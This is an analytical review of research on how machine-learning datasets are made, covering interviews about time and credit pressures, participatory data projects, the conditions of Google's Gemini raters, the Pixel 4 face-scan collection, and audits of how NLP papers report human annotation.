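Dataset builders sometimes took shortcuts for reasons other than haste. One creator of C4, a large collection of web text, explained that the team had filtered out pornography with a public list of obscene words because it did not want to decide what was obscene. The filter also removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQ people and text in marginalised dialects of English. The creator also recalled that none of the nine people on the project saw themselves as responsible for the dataset.

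Orr and Crawford also interviewed a dataset creator who believed that papers describing a dataset's weaknesses are rejected more often, because reviewers copy those weaknesses into their reviews. Authors who believe this have a reason to leave out information that later users need, whether or not it is true.

Some compromises would probably remain under any system of credit. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, interviewed 19 practitioners who worked in South Korea or the US, most of them in industry. One, a doctoral student building a dataset of supermarket goods, reduced the number of label types to speed up the work and accepted that the labels would be less exact. Detailed label schemes tire annotators and slow them down, so even a generous employer would have to choose between detail and volume. Tight budgets sometimes encouraged care. Several practitioners labelled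 a small pilot set first, because finding a flaw early was cheaper than correcting it across a whole dataset.

### Who answered and who paid

| Study | Interviewees | How the team found them | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sambasivan and colleagues | 53 practitioners, 2020 | Developer communities, mailing lists, contacts and referrals | Google |
| Cha and colleagues | 19 practitioners | Personal networks, developer and school communities, referrals | Upstage AI, a South Korean company |
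| Orr and Crawford | 18 dataset creators, 2022 | Lists of highly cited datasets, contacts and referrals | Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 dataset curators, 2023–24 | Authors of public datasets, social media, mailing lists and referrals | Sony, with university researchers |

All four teams asked participants or contacts to suggest other people to interview. This is a sensible way to find people with unusual experience, but friends and colleagues often share opinions, so thirty interviewees may hold fewer than thirty independent views. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the curators they interviewed were from North America and Europe.

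Technology companies paid for much of this research, but the findings are unflattering to them. Curators told the Sony-funded team that large companies take up responsible AI for marketing and drop it when something new comes along. Company involvement is more likely to affect who agrees to be interviewed and how freely they speak. An engineer may hesitate to criticise Google in front of Google's researchers. Orr and Crawford contacted 47 dataset creators, and only two of the 18 who agreed to take part had worked for private companies when they made their datasets. Company staff were generally reluctant to participate, so the interviews give a better picture of universities and startups than of the large firms with the most data.

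Interviews are good evidence of how a particular compromise came about, especially when the account is unflattering. The IKEA team, for example, had no obvious reason to invent a story about running out of time and money. Interviews are weaker evidence of what generally causes such compromises, because people may find it more comfortable to blame deadlines than their own judgement, and none of the four teams compared similar projects under different incentives.

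The samples also leave out anyone who never tried. Zhao and colleagues required interviewees to have already curated a dataset, and Orr and Crawford began with the most cited datasets. A doctoral student who considered two years of fieldwork but wrote four quick papers instead would qualify for neither study. If incentives deter many such people, interviews with those who persisted will understate the effect. But those who persisted and feel unrewarded may complain more than the average researcher, which would exaggerate it. Interviews with researchers who abandoned a planned dataset, or a survey of randomly chosen conference authors, would help settle this.

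### Surveys and reviews since 2023

More recent studies suggest that the complaints persist. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) reports a survey, run from June to October 2024, of 81 people who worked on languages with few digital resources. More than 67% said they had at least once not received proper credit for a project, such as pay for a long labelling job or authorship of a paper on a dataset they had helped to build. One bad experience in a career is a low threshold, and the survey had no comparison group of people who do model work, who may have similar grievances. Recruiting through social media, online groups and emails may also have attracted people with something to complain about.

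The survey is more informative about why people accepted such work. Some belonged to a volunteer community, some settled for a mention on a website or in a paper, and others believed the project would help their careers. The jobs without proper credit took anywhere from two hours or less to more than a month. Ousidhoum and colleagues argue that researchers turn to volunteer communities partly because they lack money and because commercial labelling platforms have few speakers of these languages. Participation could be the less expensive option here, contrary to what most arguments about incentives assume, with volunteers doing work that no funder would pay for. Asking volunteers for labels also does not ensure that they have any influence over the project.

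For *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 people in the US who worked with language data in late 2023, then held a discussion with five of them in March 2024. A language engineer who had spent about two years as an annotator recalled that meeting deadlines had mattered more than data quality. Another participant expected a company to look for the most data at the lowest cost before considering diversity.

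The survey answers were less bleak than the discussion. When asked how they judged annotators' work, 68% of respondents chose quality and 32% chose speed. Both accounts could be true, because a manager can value quality and still enforce a deadline that undermines it. But the five discussants were probably more critical than the other respondents, since Cunningham and colleagues picked them for their interest in the subject and the substance of their survey answers, and described them as critical practitioners.

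Time was also an obstacle to involving communities. Of the 47 respondents, 28 had considered including people from varied backgrounds in making datasets. About 45% thought the time outsiders need to become productive annotators would be a challenge. One respondent had not involved anyone because the data had usually been collected already, which suggests that some practitioners join a project too late to make it participatory, even if they want to.

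*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on companies. It reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025, covering fairness, privacy, safety and other parts of responsible AI as well as data. Practitioners had become more aware of these issues and companies had made the work more routine, but training was still limited and support from employers uneven. Companies had also begun to consult annotators, users and subject experts, though often with friction.

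The review's sources have much the same limits as the interviews about datasets. The 106 interview studies had 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 papers included controlled experiments. About 80% involved participants in the US, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia, so little of this evidence comes from the places where imported datasets are most likely to fit badly. Deng and colleagues also left out studies that looked only at academics, so their review cannot show whether pressure to publish has eased.

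Some of the missing credit may depend on the language rather than the type of work. *Structural Silence* (2026) argues that publication norms already reward corpora and benchmarks for well-resourced languages, and should do the same for languages with few resources. It doesn't measure this, but the argument fits the interviews by Ousidhoum and colleagues, in which many respondents said that projects on languages seen as low-prestige struggle for funding in both universities and companies.

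## Accounts from companies, community partners and data workers

Dataset curators see only part of how data is made. Commercial AI labs build many of the most widely used systems, community organisations supply data and local knowledge, and data workers label and rate material under time pressure. Interviews and press reports record what people in each group say about time, money and influence.

### Public participation in commercial labs

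Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts on participation. The researchers belonged to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies.

Interviewees could name many ways of involving the public, including citizens' juries and co-design workshops, but few had used them. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company about a product's design or usability, generally subject experts rather than members of the public. Some saw participation as an obligation to the people a technology affects, while others thought it was good business. Staff at larger firms often had to justify work on bias and fairness by the revenue it might bring.

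Groves and colleagues concluded that companies probably made little use of participatory methods, because most interviewees were already interested in the subject and would have known about such projects. This is plausible, but staff in a large firm may not know what other teams are doing, and some may have kept quiet about confidential work.

The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It took time and money, and its benefits were hard to quantify. One said that a company has to invest in people "before you need something from" them, which is hard to fit into a plan built around a single product. Many practitioners had no background in social science or community work. Often no one at a company was clearly responsible for participation, and one interviewee felt that people who championed it were working against the direction of the rest of the firm and got no recognition.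 Secrecy also made it harder for companies to learn from each other, because publishing a method might give away intellectual property or attract bad publicity.

Interviewees raised time to market less directly than critics of the industry might expect. Researchers without strict product deadlines had more freedom to set their own pace and had come across more co-design. But product teams also had an advantage, because people can say more about a particular product than about AI in general. One interviewee recalled asking members of the public about the benefits and harms of AI models in broad terms, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not think it had a useful effect.

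A longer schedule would not fully solve that problem for a general-purpose model, because there is no single place or group of users to consult. A company could still collect data with particular communities to improve such a model, but it would have to choose the communities and pay for each partnership separately.

The interviews ended about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they contain little about the commercial race that followed. The industry review by Deng and colleagues suggests that consultation had become more common by 2025.

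### Brokers between engineers and communities

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 participation brokers: ten at universities, five in civil society groups, two in companies and one in government. They started with authors from a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning and followed their recommendations to find others, favouring projects outside North America and Europe. They sought projects that other researchers admired as collaborative, so the difficulties they found arose in some of the better examples of participatory work.

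Brokers started most of the projects and relied heavily on organisations they already knew to find participants. They usually recruited a system's future users, such as doctors, rather than the people it would affect, such as patients. They had to turn what participants told them into data a model could use. Each example used to train a classification model must have a label from a set list, so discussions about a community's problems could become discussions about data formats, which frustrated some participants.

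Even a patient, well-funded team would face this difficulty because it would still need labels, so career incentives aren't the cause. Such a team could, however, let participants write the labels and drop a task that the labels described badly.

Brokers also described pressures that do come from institutions. Several said their organisations emphasised data processing and modelling over the skills needed to run participatory labelling. On one project, data scientists grew frustrated because building relationships left them less time for the technical questions they enjoyed. Publication venues favoured general findings, but the projects concerned particular settings. The usual criteria for judging models rarely included the number or diversity of participants. Zhao and colleagues heard similar complaints from dataset curators.

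Participants sometimes gained influence without a slow collection process. In several projects in Africa and South Asia, brokers cared more about having a "good enough" model than a perfectly tailored one, and they wanted local experts to test its output and decide whether it was ready to use. This gave people power over whether the model was used, even if engineers elsewhere had designed it.

### What happens when the grant ends

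In interviews held between August and October 2023 for *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), 16 people from non-profits, international organisations and government agencies described 14 AI projects. Only two projects had reached real use. One was a chatbot that answered farmers' questions, and the other was a platform that helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections.

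Funding often determined a project's subject as well as its length. One organisation proposed several ideas when it applied for a technology company's grant. The company chose one about analysing policy documents, although the organisation had a different priority. The grant provided three months of help from a student research team, so the project was limited to what the students could finish in that time. They built a model and the project led to a publication, but the organisation never used the model because the technical support had ended.

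A longer grant did not guarantee a better result. A project to track bees in Indian cities had a year of funding, which was too short for so difficult a task. In another year-long project, staff measured grass in the field, collecting about a thousand data points to train a model to judge grassland quality from satellite images. The technical support stopped when the funding ran out, and the organisation got no working software from the data.

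Partners also had to get permission and earn trust, which did not always fit a technical team's timetable. One had obtained government ethics approval to collect images for estimating child malnutrition. Another worked on a service that sent health information to mothers by phone, and had to persuade people wary of scams to share their numbers, much as the Kenyan speech collectors did. Some partners improved the models directly. When data scientists on a three-month summer programme reported more than 90% accuracy, the agency's project manager suspected that their model fitted its training data too closely to work on new cases.

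Universities had their own reasons to stop early. One partner said that research labs finish the paper "and that's it". Another worked on a language model for Indigenous languages and wanted to know how many Indigenous people were using it, but the partnership produced publications instead. The same person had considered naming the university as leader of a funding application because universities usually won. A funder that favours established institutions can therefore take control away from a community before anyone collects data.

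Lin and colleagues point out that in both successful projects the community organisation had a clear need, helped choose the solution and arranged training or technical support it could use afterwards. The election platform ran on a simple statistical model. Community organisations started seven of the 14 projects, but five of those had not reached use, so starting a project was not enough. The sample is small, and some projects were still under way at the time of the interviews. Others may have failed because the task was too hard. Lin and colleagues found their interviewees through projects with a public presence in English. These probably had more resources than most, so less visible projects may do worse.

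Several organisations still thought the work had been worthwhile because it helped them understand their problem better or brought publicity that helped them apply for funding. These benefits can keep an organisation willing to take part even if it never receives the promised tool.

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers who had done such work. In most of the projects the researchers made the first contact, commonly through an existing organisation. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits but could not set up a collaboration. Personal contacts save time and bring some trust, but relying on them leaves out communities that know no researchers. One interviewee left out a group with a stake in the project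 because ethics review and other logistics could have added years to the study, and regretted doing so.

Three of the five said that non-profits were no longer using algorithms the researchers had given them. Some researchers had moved to another university, and some non-profits had changed how they collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Few funders pay to maintain finished systems, which was another reason. Career incentives also affected how much effort researchers were willing to make. Several interviewees needed a technical contribution from each collaboration, and one suggested that someone who wanted to do good without the extra work of involving communities might achieve more by working on open-source software.

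Their best answer was to keep a partnership going for years. A senior researcher maintains the relationship, and each new student takes on a smaller problem within it. Building trust takes a lot of work, but several papers can then benefit from it. This would improve the odds in the earlier invented example, where a single dataset paper had to justify a year's work. The arrangement works best for people who already have a secure job.

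### Testing the charge of participation washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that a project can use the language of participation to make an unequal exchange look fair. They distinguish three kinds of participation:

- **Participation as work** includes taking the photographs that end up in a training set, labelling them for pay, or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. The people involved usually have no say in the system and may not know they have helped to build it.
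- **Participation as consultation** means asking people for their views over a short period, for example in a workshop. The designers still decide what to do with the answers.
- **Participation as justice** means a long-term partnership that tries to change who has power over a system.

Sloane and colleagues think companies struggle with the third kind of participation because software makes money by spreading to new markets at little extra cost. Consulting each new community adds to that cost, so a company may consult people early in development and then expand without doing so again. The researchers want companies to ask for consent, pay people for their contributions and design each consultation for its setting.

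The strongest evidence of participation washing comes from a single practitioner at a large company, whom Groves and colleagues interviewed. The practitioner recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof of fairness.

Other evidence in the same study suggests that companies didn't want participation mainly for their image. They had little incentive to publish what they did, and a firm concerned with its image would presumably advertise it. Two interviewees also raised participation washing themselves as a worry. Criticism of participation washing may lead companies to do even less participatory work if people who care about the issue avoid such work because they can't do it perfectly.

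The charge of pretence fits less well for the projects that Lin and colleagues studied, though the partnerships were unequal and could be unfair. Funders and technical teams often overrode community partners' goals, and the researchers got papers while the partners rarely got working tools. But the partner organisations had their own reasons for joining, such as gaining credibility with future funders, and some had asked for the partnership.

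A project may also involve the public to save money. Fassbender and Henderson (2024), in *Participatory to what end?*, reviewed published accounts of 27 data projects with outside participants. Some, including one that mapped pedestrian routes, gave volunteers laborious tasks because contractors would have cost more or because the project had too little funding. Many were trying to serve a public interest rather than make a profit. Using volunteers to save money is honest if the organisers say so, and it resembles the volunteer language projects that Ousidhoum and colleagues described.

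### Raters with fifteen minutes per task

Companies pay contract workers, called raters, to compare, correct or score chatbot responses. This work helps a company see how well a model is doing. Google hired many of the raters for Gemini, its main family of AI models, through a contractor called GlobalLogic.

casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 report for which *The Guardian* spoke to ten of Google's raters. They described tighter and tighter deadlines and feared that the product was unsafe. One had started at GlobalLogic in early 2024 with 30 minutes for each task. About six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words, and sometimes more.

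Reading a 500-word response takes about two minutes. If it contains ten facts to check, a 30-minute timer leaves nearly three minutes for each, and a 15-minute timer leaves about 80 seconds. Eighty seconds may be enough to check the date of a battle, but it is very little time to check a drug dose. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes another rater from the same report, who felt pressure to work faster while editing material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Raters earned between $16 and $21 an hour.

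Google replied that raters provide outside feedback that helps it measure its systems, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would not directly affect Gemini's training, but they could still cause Google to misjudge the model's quality and release the wrong version or fix the wrong problem.

Similar complaints had appeared two years earlier, at other contractors. In 2023 Bloomberg spoke to people who reviewed answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, they worked for Appen and Accenture, and some raters reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour. OSnews quotes a passage from the investigation in which six workers said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as Google raced against OpenAI. Bloomberg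 also obtained documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, so the evidence of tight deadlines doesn't rest only on what unhappy workers remembered. The timer was 15 minutes in 2025, but the tasks may have been quite different, so the longer limit doesn't show that pressure had eased.

Raters' lack of expertise also threatened quality. Android Authority wrote that Gemini raters could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, for example in coding or mathematics. It was responding to a December 2024 report by the news site TechCrunch, which found that GlobalLogic had withdrawn this permission. Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. Google might use these notes to discount the ratings later, but the change still required raters to work on questions outside their expertise.

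Recruitment was also hurried. A Gemini worker told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that recruiters were desperate for labour because they burned people out quickly. Workers there also said recruiters had misled them about the job. About 90 outside firms were involved, many competing for contracts with GlobalLogic, so there could be several companies between a worker and Google.

This chain makes responsibility hard to trace. GlobalLogic later cut about 200 people from the project, some of whom had tried to form a union and said the company was retaliating. Google responded that GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions, Tom's Hardware reported. That may be correct under employment law, but a client can affect those conditions without directing workers itself, through the price it pays and the deadlines it sets.

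Research on annotation firms, summarised by Lin and colleagues, suggests that the firms' instructions and performance measures favour the views of managers and clients, and that insecure jobs leave workers little room to interpret the data differently. A worker who knows that a word means something else in her dialect may have neither the time to explain this nor the authority to change the label. Paying her for more time would help only if she could also question the instructions.

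### Face scans for the Pixel phone

In 2019 Google was preparing the Pixel 4, a phone with face unlock. Face recognition systems had often worked less well for people with darker skin, and Google wanted a more varied set of faces. It used workers from the staffing company Randstad to collect face scans from the public.

In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* published accounts from people who had worked on the collection. They said they had been told to seek out people with darker skin, and that Randstad had sent a team to Atlanta to approach homeless people, who were thought less likely to talk to the press. Some said managers had encouraged them to hide that the phone was recording video, and to present the scan as a game or a quick test of a new device. Participants received a $5 gift card.

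Google said it was taking the claims seriously and investigating them. It defended the aim of the collection, saying a diverse sample was important for building a fair and secure feature. It also said the alleged deception would violate its rules for volunteer studies and the training it had given. It then suspended the collection. The accounts attributed the instruction about homeless people to Randstad and did not establish that Google had known of it.

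Sloane and colleagues cite the collection as an example of participation as work, in which people give up their data for a nominal reward and have little power over the terms. They add that these people often get partial or deceptive information and cannot easily refuse the money. Anyone who signed a consent form without knowing what the phone was recording had not given informed consent.

Google had noticed a gap in its data and paid to send people out to fill it, which cost more than scraping photographs would have. But it set a target for whose faces to collect without giving those people any influence over the project. If Randstad judged its teams by the number of scans they brought back, the multitask model would predict that collectors would produce more scans and take less care over consent, which is harder to count. A slower schedule might have reduced the temptation to neglect consent.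 A local organisation with the power to stop the project would probably have protected people better, because it could have objected to the approach before the first scan.

### How far the testimony reaches

All four interview studies had trouble getting people to talk, and each missed a different group.

| Study | Whom the researchers approached | Who took part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and colleagues | 47 people, plus two open calls | 12 people | Labs outside North America and Europe |
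| Cooper and Zafiroglu | 34 potential interviewees | 18 brokers | Industry, government and the participants themselves |
| Lin and colleagues | 50 organisations | 16 people, some by referral | Projects with little publicity in English |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 researchers | 5 researchers | Community groups |

The researchers' networks also overlapped. Vukosi Marivate, a leader of the South African speech project *Swivuriso*, was one of the brokers who spoke to Cooper and Zafiroglu, and Kim and colleagues chose participants they already knew of. As with the curators, agreement among acquaintances is weak evidence. Agreement between university researchers and community partners is stronger evidence because their interests differ. Both describe tools falling out of use when funding ends or a student leaves.

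Press reports on data workers have a different bias. Ten of the thousands of raters GlobalLogic hired can establish that a 15-minute timer existed, but not how many people worked under it. Reporters may hear mostly from workers who are angry or organising a union. Fear has the opposite effect, because it discourages workers with complaints from speaking. The rater who called her colleagues underpaid asked *The Guardian* for anonymity because she feared reprisals. According to Fortune (2025), a labour complaint alleges that GlobalLogic restricted workers' use of online social spaces after one of them circulated a survey about pay. Outsiders can't tell whether satisfied or frightened workers make up more of those who stay silent.

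Workers can report how their deadlines changed, but they seldom see what happened to the quality of ratings overall. GlobalLogic and Google are better placed to compare ratings made under the 30-minute and 15-minute timers. Outsiders have to rely on experiments in which researchers vary workers' time and pay and then check their answers.

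## What analyses of published papers show

Published papers form a record that anyone can count, whereas interviews depend on memory and on who agrees to talk. Authors also write papers to persuade reviewers, so they give clues about what researchers expect reviewers to reward. Several teams have read large numbers of papers to learn which qualities authors praise, how they describe the people who label data, and whose datasets they use. The best-known of these studies appeared in 2021, before chatbots changed the field. Two large counts from 2026 help show which of the earlier findings have lasted.

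### What highly cited papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, analysed the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. They chose these papers because authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, and citations show which papers the community then took up.

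Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences, and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added new values as they found them, ending with 59. Pairs of researchers read 40% of the papers independently and agreed on 87% of their judgements about individual values. After correcting for chance, agreement was only moderate, at 0.45 where 1 is perfect, but the readers mostly agreed on which values were the most common.

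Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the 100 papers, followed by generalization (89%), links to earlier research (88%), numerical evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most papers (68%) did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 4% made a rigorous case for one. Two papers mentioned possible harms, and one of those went on to discuss them.

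None of this measures how researchers got their data. Efficiency, for example, includes speed and low cost but also saving memory or needing fewer labels, and a team that needs fewer labels could afford better ones. Generalization is more clearly relevant to context-specific data. If researchers win approval by showing that a method works in many settings, a dataset made for one place does little to help them.

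The newest papers in the sample are from 2019. NeurIPS introduced a checklist on responsible research in 2021, so the finding that few papers mention harms is probably out of date. Ties to industry may have lasted longer. The share of papers with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, which makes it hard to separate academic from industry incentives in the most influential work.

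*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science. It leaves to future work the question most relevant here, whether the values authors express are associated with citations, funding or seniority. Automatic methods may also miss subtle values and favour obvious ones, as keyword searches and simple classifiers did when Birhane and colleagues tried them on their own sample.

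### Four preferences in computer vision datasets

Papers that introduce datasets are closer to the subject. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, proposed studying the history of benchmark datasets, including whose values had shaped the choice of data and who had done the work. In August 2021 a group of researchers released a close reading of papers on datasets for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They recorded set details about each paper and also looked for recurring themes. They concluded that dataset authors valued:

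- **efficiency over care**, meaning speed and scale ahead of attention to the people and material involved;
- **universality over contextuality**, meaning data that should serve everywhere ahead of data for a particular setting;
- **impartiality over positionality**, meaning labels that look neutral ahead of an account of who made them and from what point of view;
- **model work over data work**.

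These preferences match what curators told Zhao and colleagues, and are almost exactly what critics say the field's institutions reward. But the evidence for them comes partly from what papers leave out, and a team that spent a month gaining people's trust may have cut its account of that work to fit a page limit. Even then, the cut is some evidence of what the team thought reviewers wanted to read.

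The two counts from 2026 cover language data, so they can't replicate the vision study, but they allow a rough check on each preference in a related field.

### An audit of who labels language data

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe human annotation, which includes labelling text, rating a model's output and writing examples. They searched titles and abstracts from the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading society for natural language processing, for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". They found 1,603 papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks.

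Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To test it, researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2%). Agreement was high on concrete facts such as the rate of pay, but two people agreed on the annotators' level of expertise only 52% of the time.

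Each task gets a *reportage score*:

score = details reported ÷ details that apply to the task

Ten details apply to every task, including the annotators' training, pay, language proficiency and education. Others depend on the task. For example, a task done by one person isn't marked down for not reporting agreement between annotators. For subjective topics such as hate speech or humour, the score also covers the annotators' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

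Suppose one doctor labels 500 medical notes, and the paper gives the doctor's source, expertise and education, the number of annotators and the number of notes. The paper has reported five of ten details, so it scores 0.5. If the doctor had instead judged whether 500 jokes were sexist, the same description would score five out of 15, or 0.33.

Papers reported practical details most often, such as how they had recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they had annotated (86.0%). Many of the details that would help a reader judge the labels were rarer, although most became more common:

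| Detail in the paper | 2018–21 (766 tasks) | 2022–25 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that others could reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training for annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific rate or amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
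| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Checks that removed bad labels or annotators | 28.1% | 23.9% |

The audit's coding rules inflate some of its other figures. It counts expertise as reported in 86.5% of tasks, but this includes every task that the model judged to need no special knowledge. Without those, the figure is about 47%. Reporting of education rose from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the rules mark education as reported whenever a paper calls its annotators experts. Most of the apparent gain comes from the growing share of tasks with expert annotators, which nearly doubled from 19.2% to 37.2%.

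Over the same period, the share of tasks that used only crowdworkers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, while the share done by students, specialists, hired assistants and other named groups rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if incentives pushed researchers steadily towards the fastest source of labels. Models may have taken over much of the easy labelling and left the hard cases to experts, but the audit's data can't show whether this happened.

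In 2022 ACL venues introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend to reporting scores before and after that year and found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, jumped slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have written down habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS had introduced a similar one a year earlier. A gradual effect would also be hard to detect with only four years of data on either side.

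Authors described annotation more fully when they were building a dataset than when they were using people to judge a model's output, and the gap lasted throughout the period. This may be because authors take most care over the part of a paper that reviewers will examine as its main contribution. Evaluations may also be smaller jobs that seem to need less explanation.

The findings support the vision study's claim about impartiality. Majority vote settled disagreements in 336 tasks, while only 14 kept the spread of opinions as the label. Most papers described no way of resolving disagreement. Fewer than 35% of papers on subjective topics reported whether the annotators were native speakers, although background matters most for these topics.

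The percentages are probably somewhat too high for the field as a whole, because authors who mention annotation in a title or abstract tend to take an interest in it. But the audit leaves out LREC, a conference mostly about language resources, where slow and careful datasets are more likely to appear. None of the 26 categories covers whether annotators helped choose the labels or could object to the task, so a project could score highly even if its annotators had no influence over it.

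### Where cultural datasets come from

Context-specific collection should be common in research on whether language systems understand particular cultures, if it is common anywhere. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed this research in *CULTUREMINE*. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's online library, for papers with "culture" or "cultural" in the title or abstract, used a language model to narrow the list, and read the remaining papers. The final set had 378 papers, of which 320 presented datasets.

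The datasets came from four kinds of source, often in combination:

- **people**, including crowdworkers, native speakers and specialists such as historians or lawyers;
- **existing material**, such as social media, exams, children's books and Wikipedia;
- **cultural research**, such as theories of human values or the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in many countries;
- **machines**, which translate existing data or generate new examples.

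Two combinations were most common. In one, researchers took material from books, local websites or image collections, and people then wrote questions about it, translated it or checked it. In the other, a language model expanded a small set of examples or drafted new ones, and people usually supplied the starting material or checked the results.

The most frequent sources included native speakers and cultural experts, books and similar reference material, machine generation and web data. Most of this field therefore does more than scrape the web, and calling it careless would be unfair. But a native speaker who checks a model's drafts has far less say than the Kidaw'ida speakers who wrote their own sentences. The survey's categories don't distinguish these two roles, and none covers community-led collection, so the survey cannot show how much of the work was participatory.

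Researchers used theories and value surveys much less. Chakraborty and colleagues see convenience and scale as trading off against depth and precision. They also found that 72.8% of papers used language as a stand-in for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Among the papers that used language and covered at most ten groups, over half included English and about a third Chinese. Only nine of the 113 languages in those papers appeared 20 or more times. Treating all Arabic speakers as one culture is a mild form of the universality that the vision study described, even when the research is meant to correct it.

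The preference for model work over data work does not hold here. The survey found more than 100 datasets that test or teach cultural knowledge, but fewer than 20 papers that improve how systems handle it. Datasets outnumbered improvements to systems by a similar margin for safety and for values. Researchers can evidently publish cultural datasets, but many of these datasets are used to measure models, which suits a field that rewards benchmarks. Chakraborty and colleagues recorded how teams made the datasets, but not how long it took.

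The survey recommends that the field put more effort into systems and reuse existing tools that generate cultural data, as a scalable alternative to building datasets from scratch. That is sensible if many of the datasets overlap, but it would do little for a language such as Kidaw'ida, which has hardly any text for a generator to learn from. The survey could also have missed small community projects, because it relied mainly on one library and its larger search excluded papers of six pages or fewer.

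### Reusing a few well-known datasets

Dataset curators get credit only if other people use their datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Within communities working on the same task, researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. They also adopted many datasets made for other tasks. Across the field, use centred on datasets from a few elite institutions.

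Each pattern makes sense for the individual researcher. Using a familiar dataset saves months of collection and gives reviewers a comparison they recognise. Borrowing one from another task also saves that time, but its makers chose the contents to answer a different question. Together these choices make it harder for a new dataset from a less famous university to find users, especially a local one, since general datasets seem more likely to earn recognition.

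Concentration also has benefits. Researchers need to test models on the same data to compare them fairly, and shared datasets make it easier to tell whether the field is making progress. Elite institutions may produce better datasets, or may have the money to make large ones. Usage counts can't distinguish datasets that are popular because of their quality from those that are popular because of their makers' money or prestige.

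Later counts in smaller fields are mixed. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers 204 papers that use data about teaching and learning. They used 172 open datasets, of which 116 (67.4%) had appeared somewhere before. Winning an award in the field did not guarantee reuse. Two winning datasets appeared six times each, and another appeared once.

*LAND* (2026) covers neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system. Researchers in that field cite about 14 datasets for each new one. This suggests healthy reuse, though citations overstate how often researchers use the data because they sometimes cite a dataset's paper for its other contributions. These counts don't cover machine learning as a whole, and they can't show whether the concentration that Koch and colleagues found kept growing after 2020.

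### More papers, and the care behind them

Critics often blame careless data on pressure to publish. Birhane and colleagues describe acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML as a valuable commodity that people use to judge researchers. The volume of papers has also grown. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found about two and a half times as many annotation tasks in papers from 2022–25 as in those from 2018–21. In March 2026, a search of the ACL Anthology for "culture" or "cultural" returned more than 700 papers from the previous two years, and over half of the papers that Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed were from 2025.

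A field can publish more papers because it has more researchers, even if no one writes faster. Measuring the pressure on individuals would require counting papers per author at the same career stage. Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that French biologists hired in 2013 had nearly twice as many publications as those hired in 2005, but their field hires and publishes differently from machine learning.

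Reporting mostly improved as the number of papers grew, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that more papers mean less care. It isn't conclusive, because after 2022 the improvement slowed and checks that removed bad labels became less common. The number of tasks rose sharply at the same time, but large language models were also spreading. In the audit, the purpose of the annotation predicted quality control and openness about recruitment and pay better than the year did. Authors can also learn to describe their work more fully without doing it more carefully.

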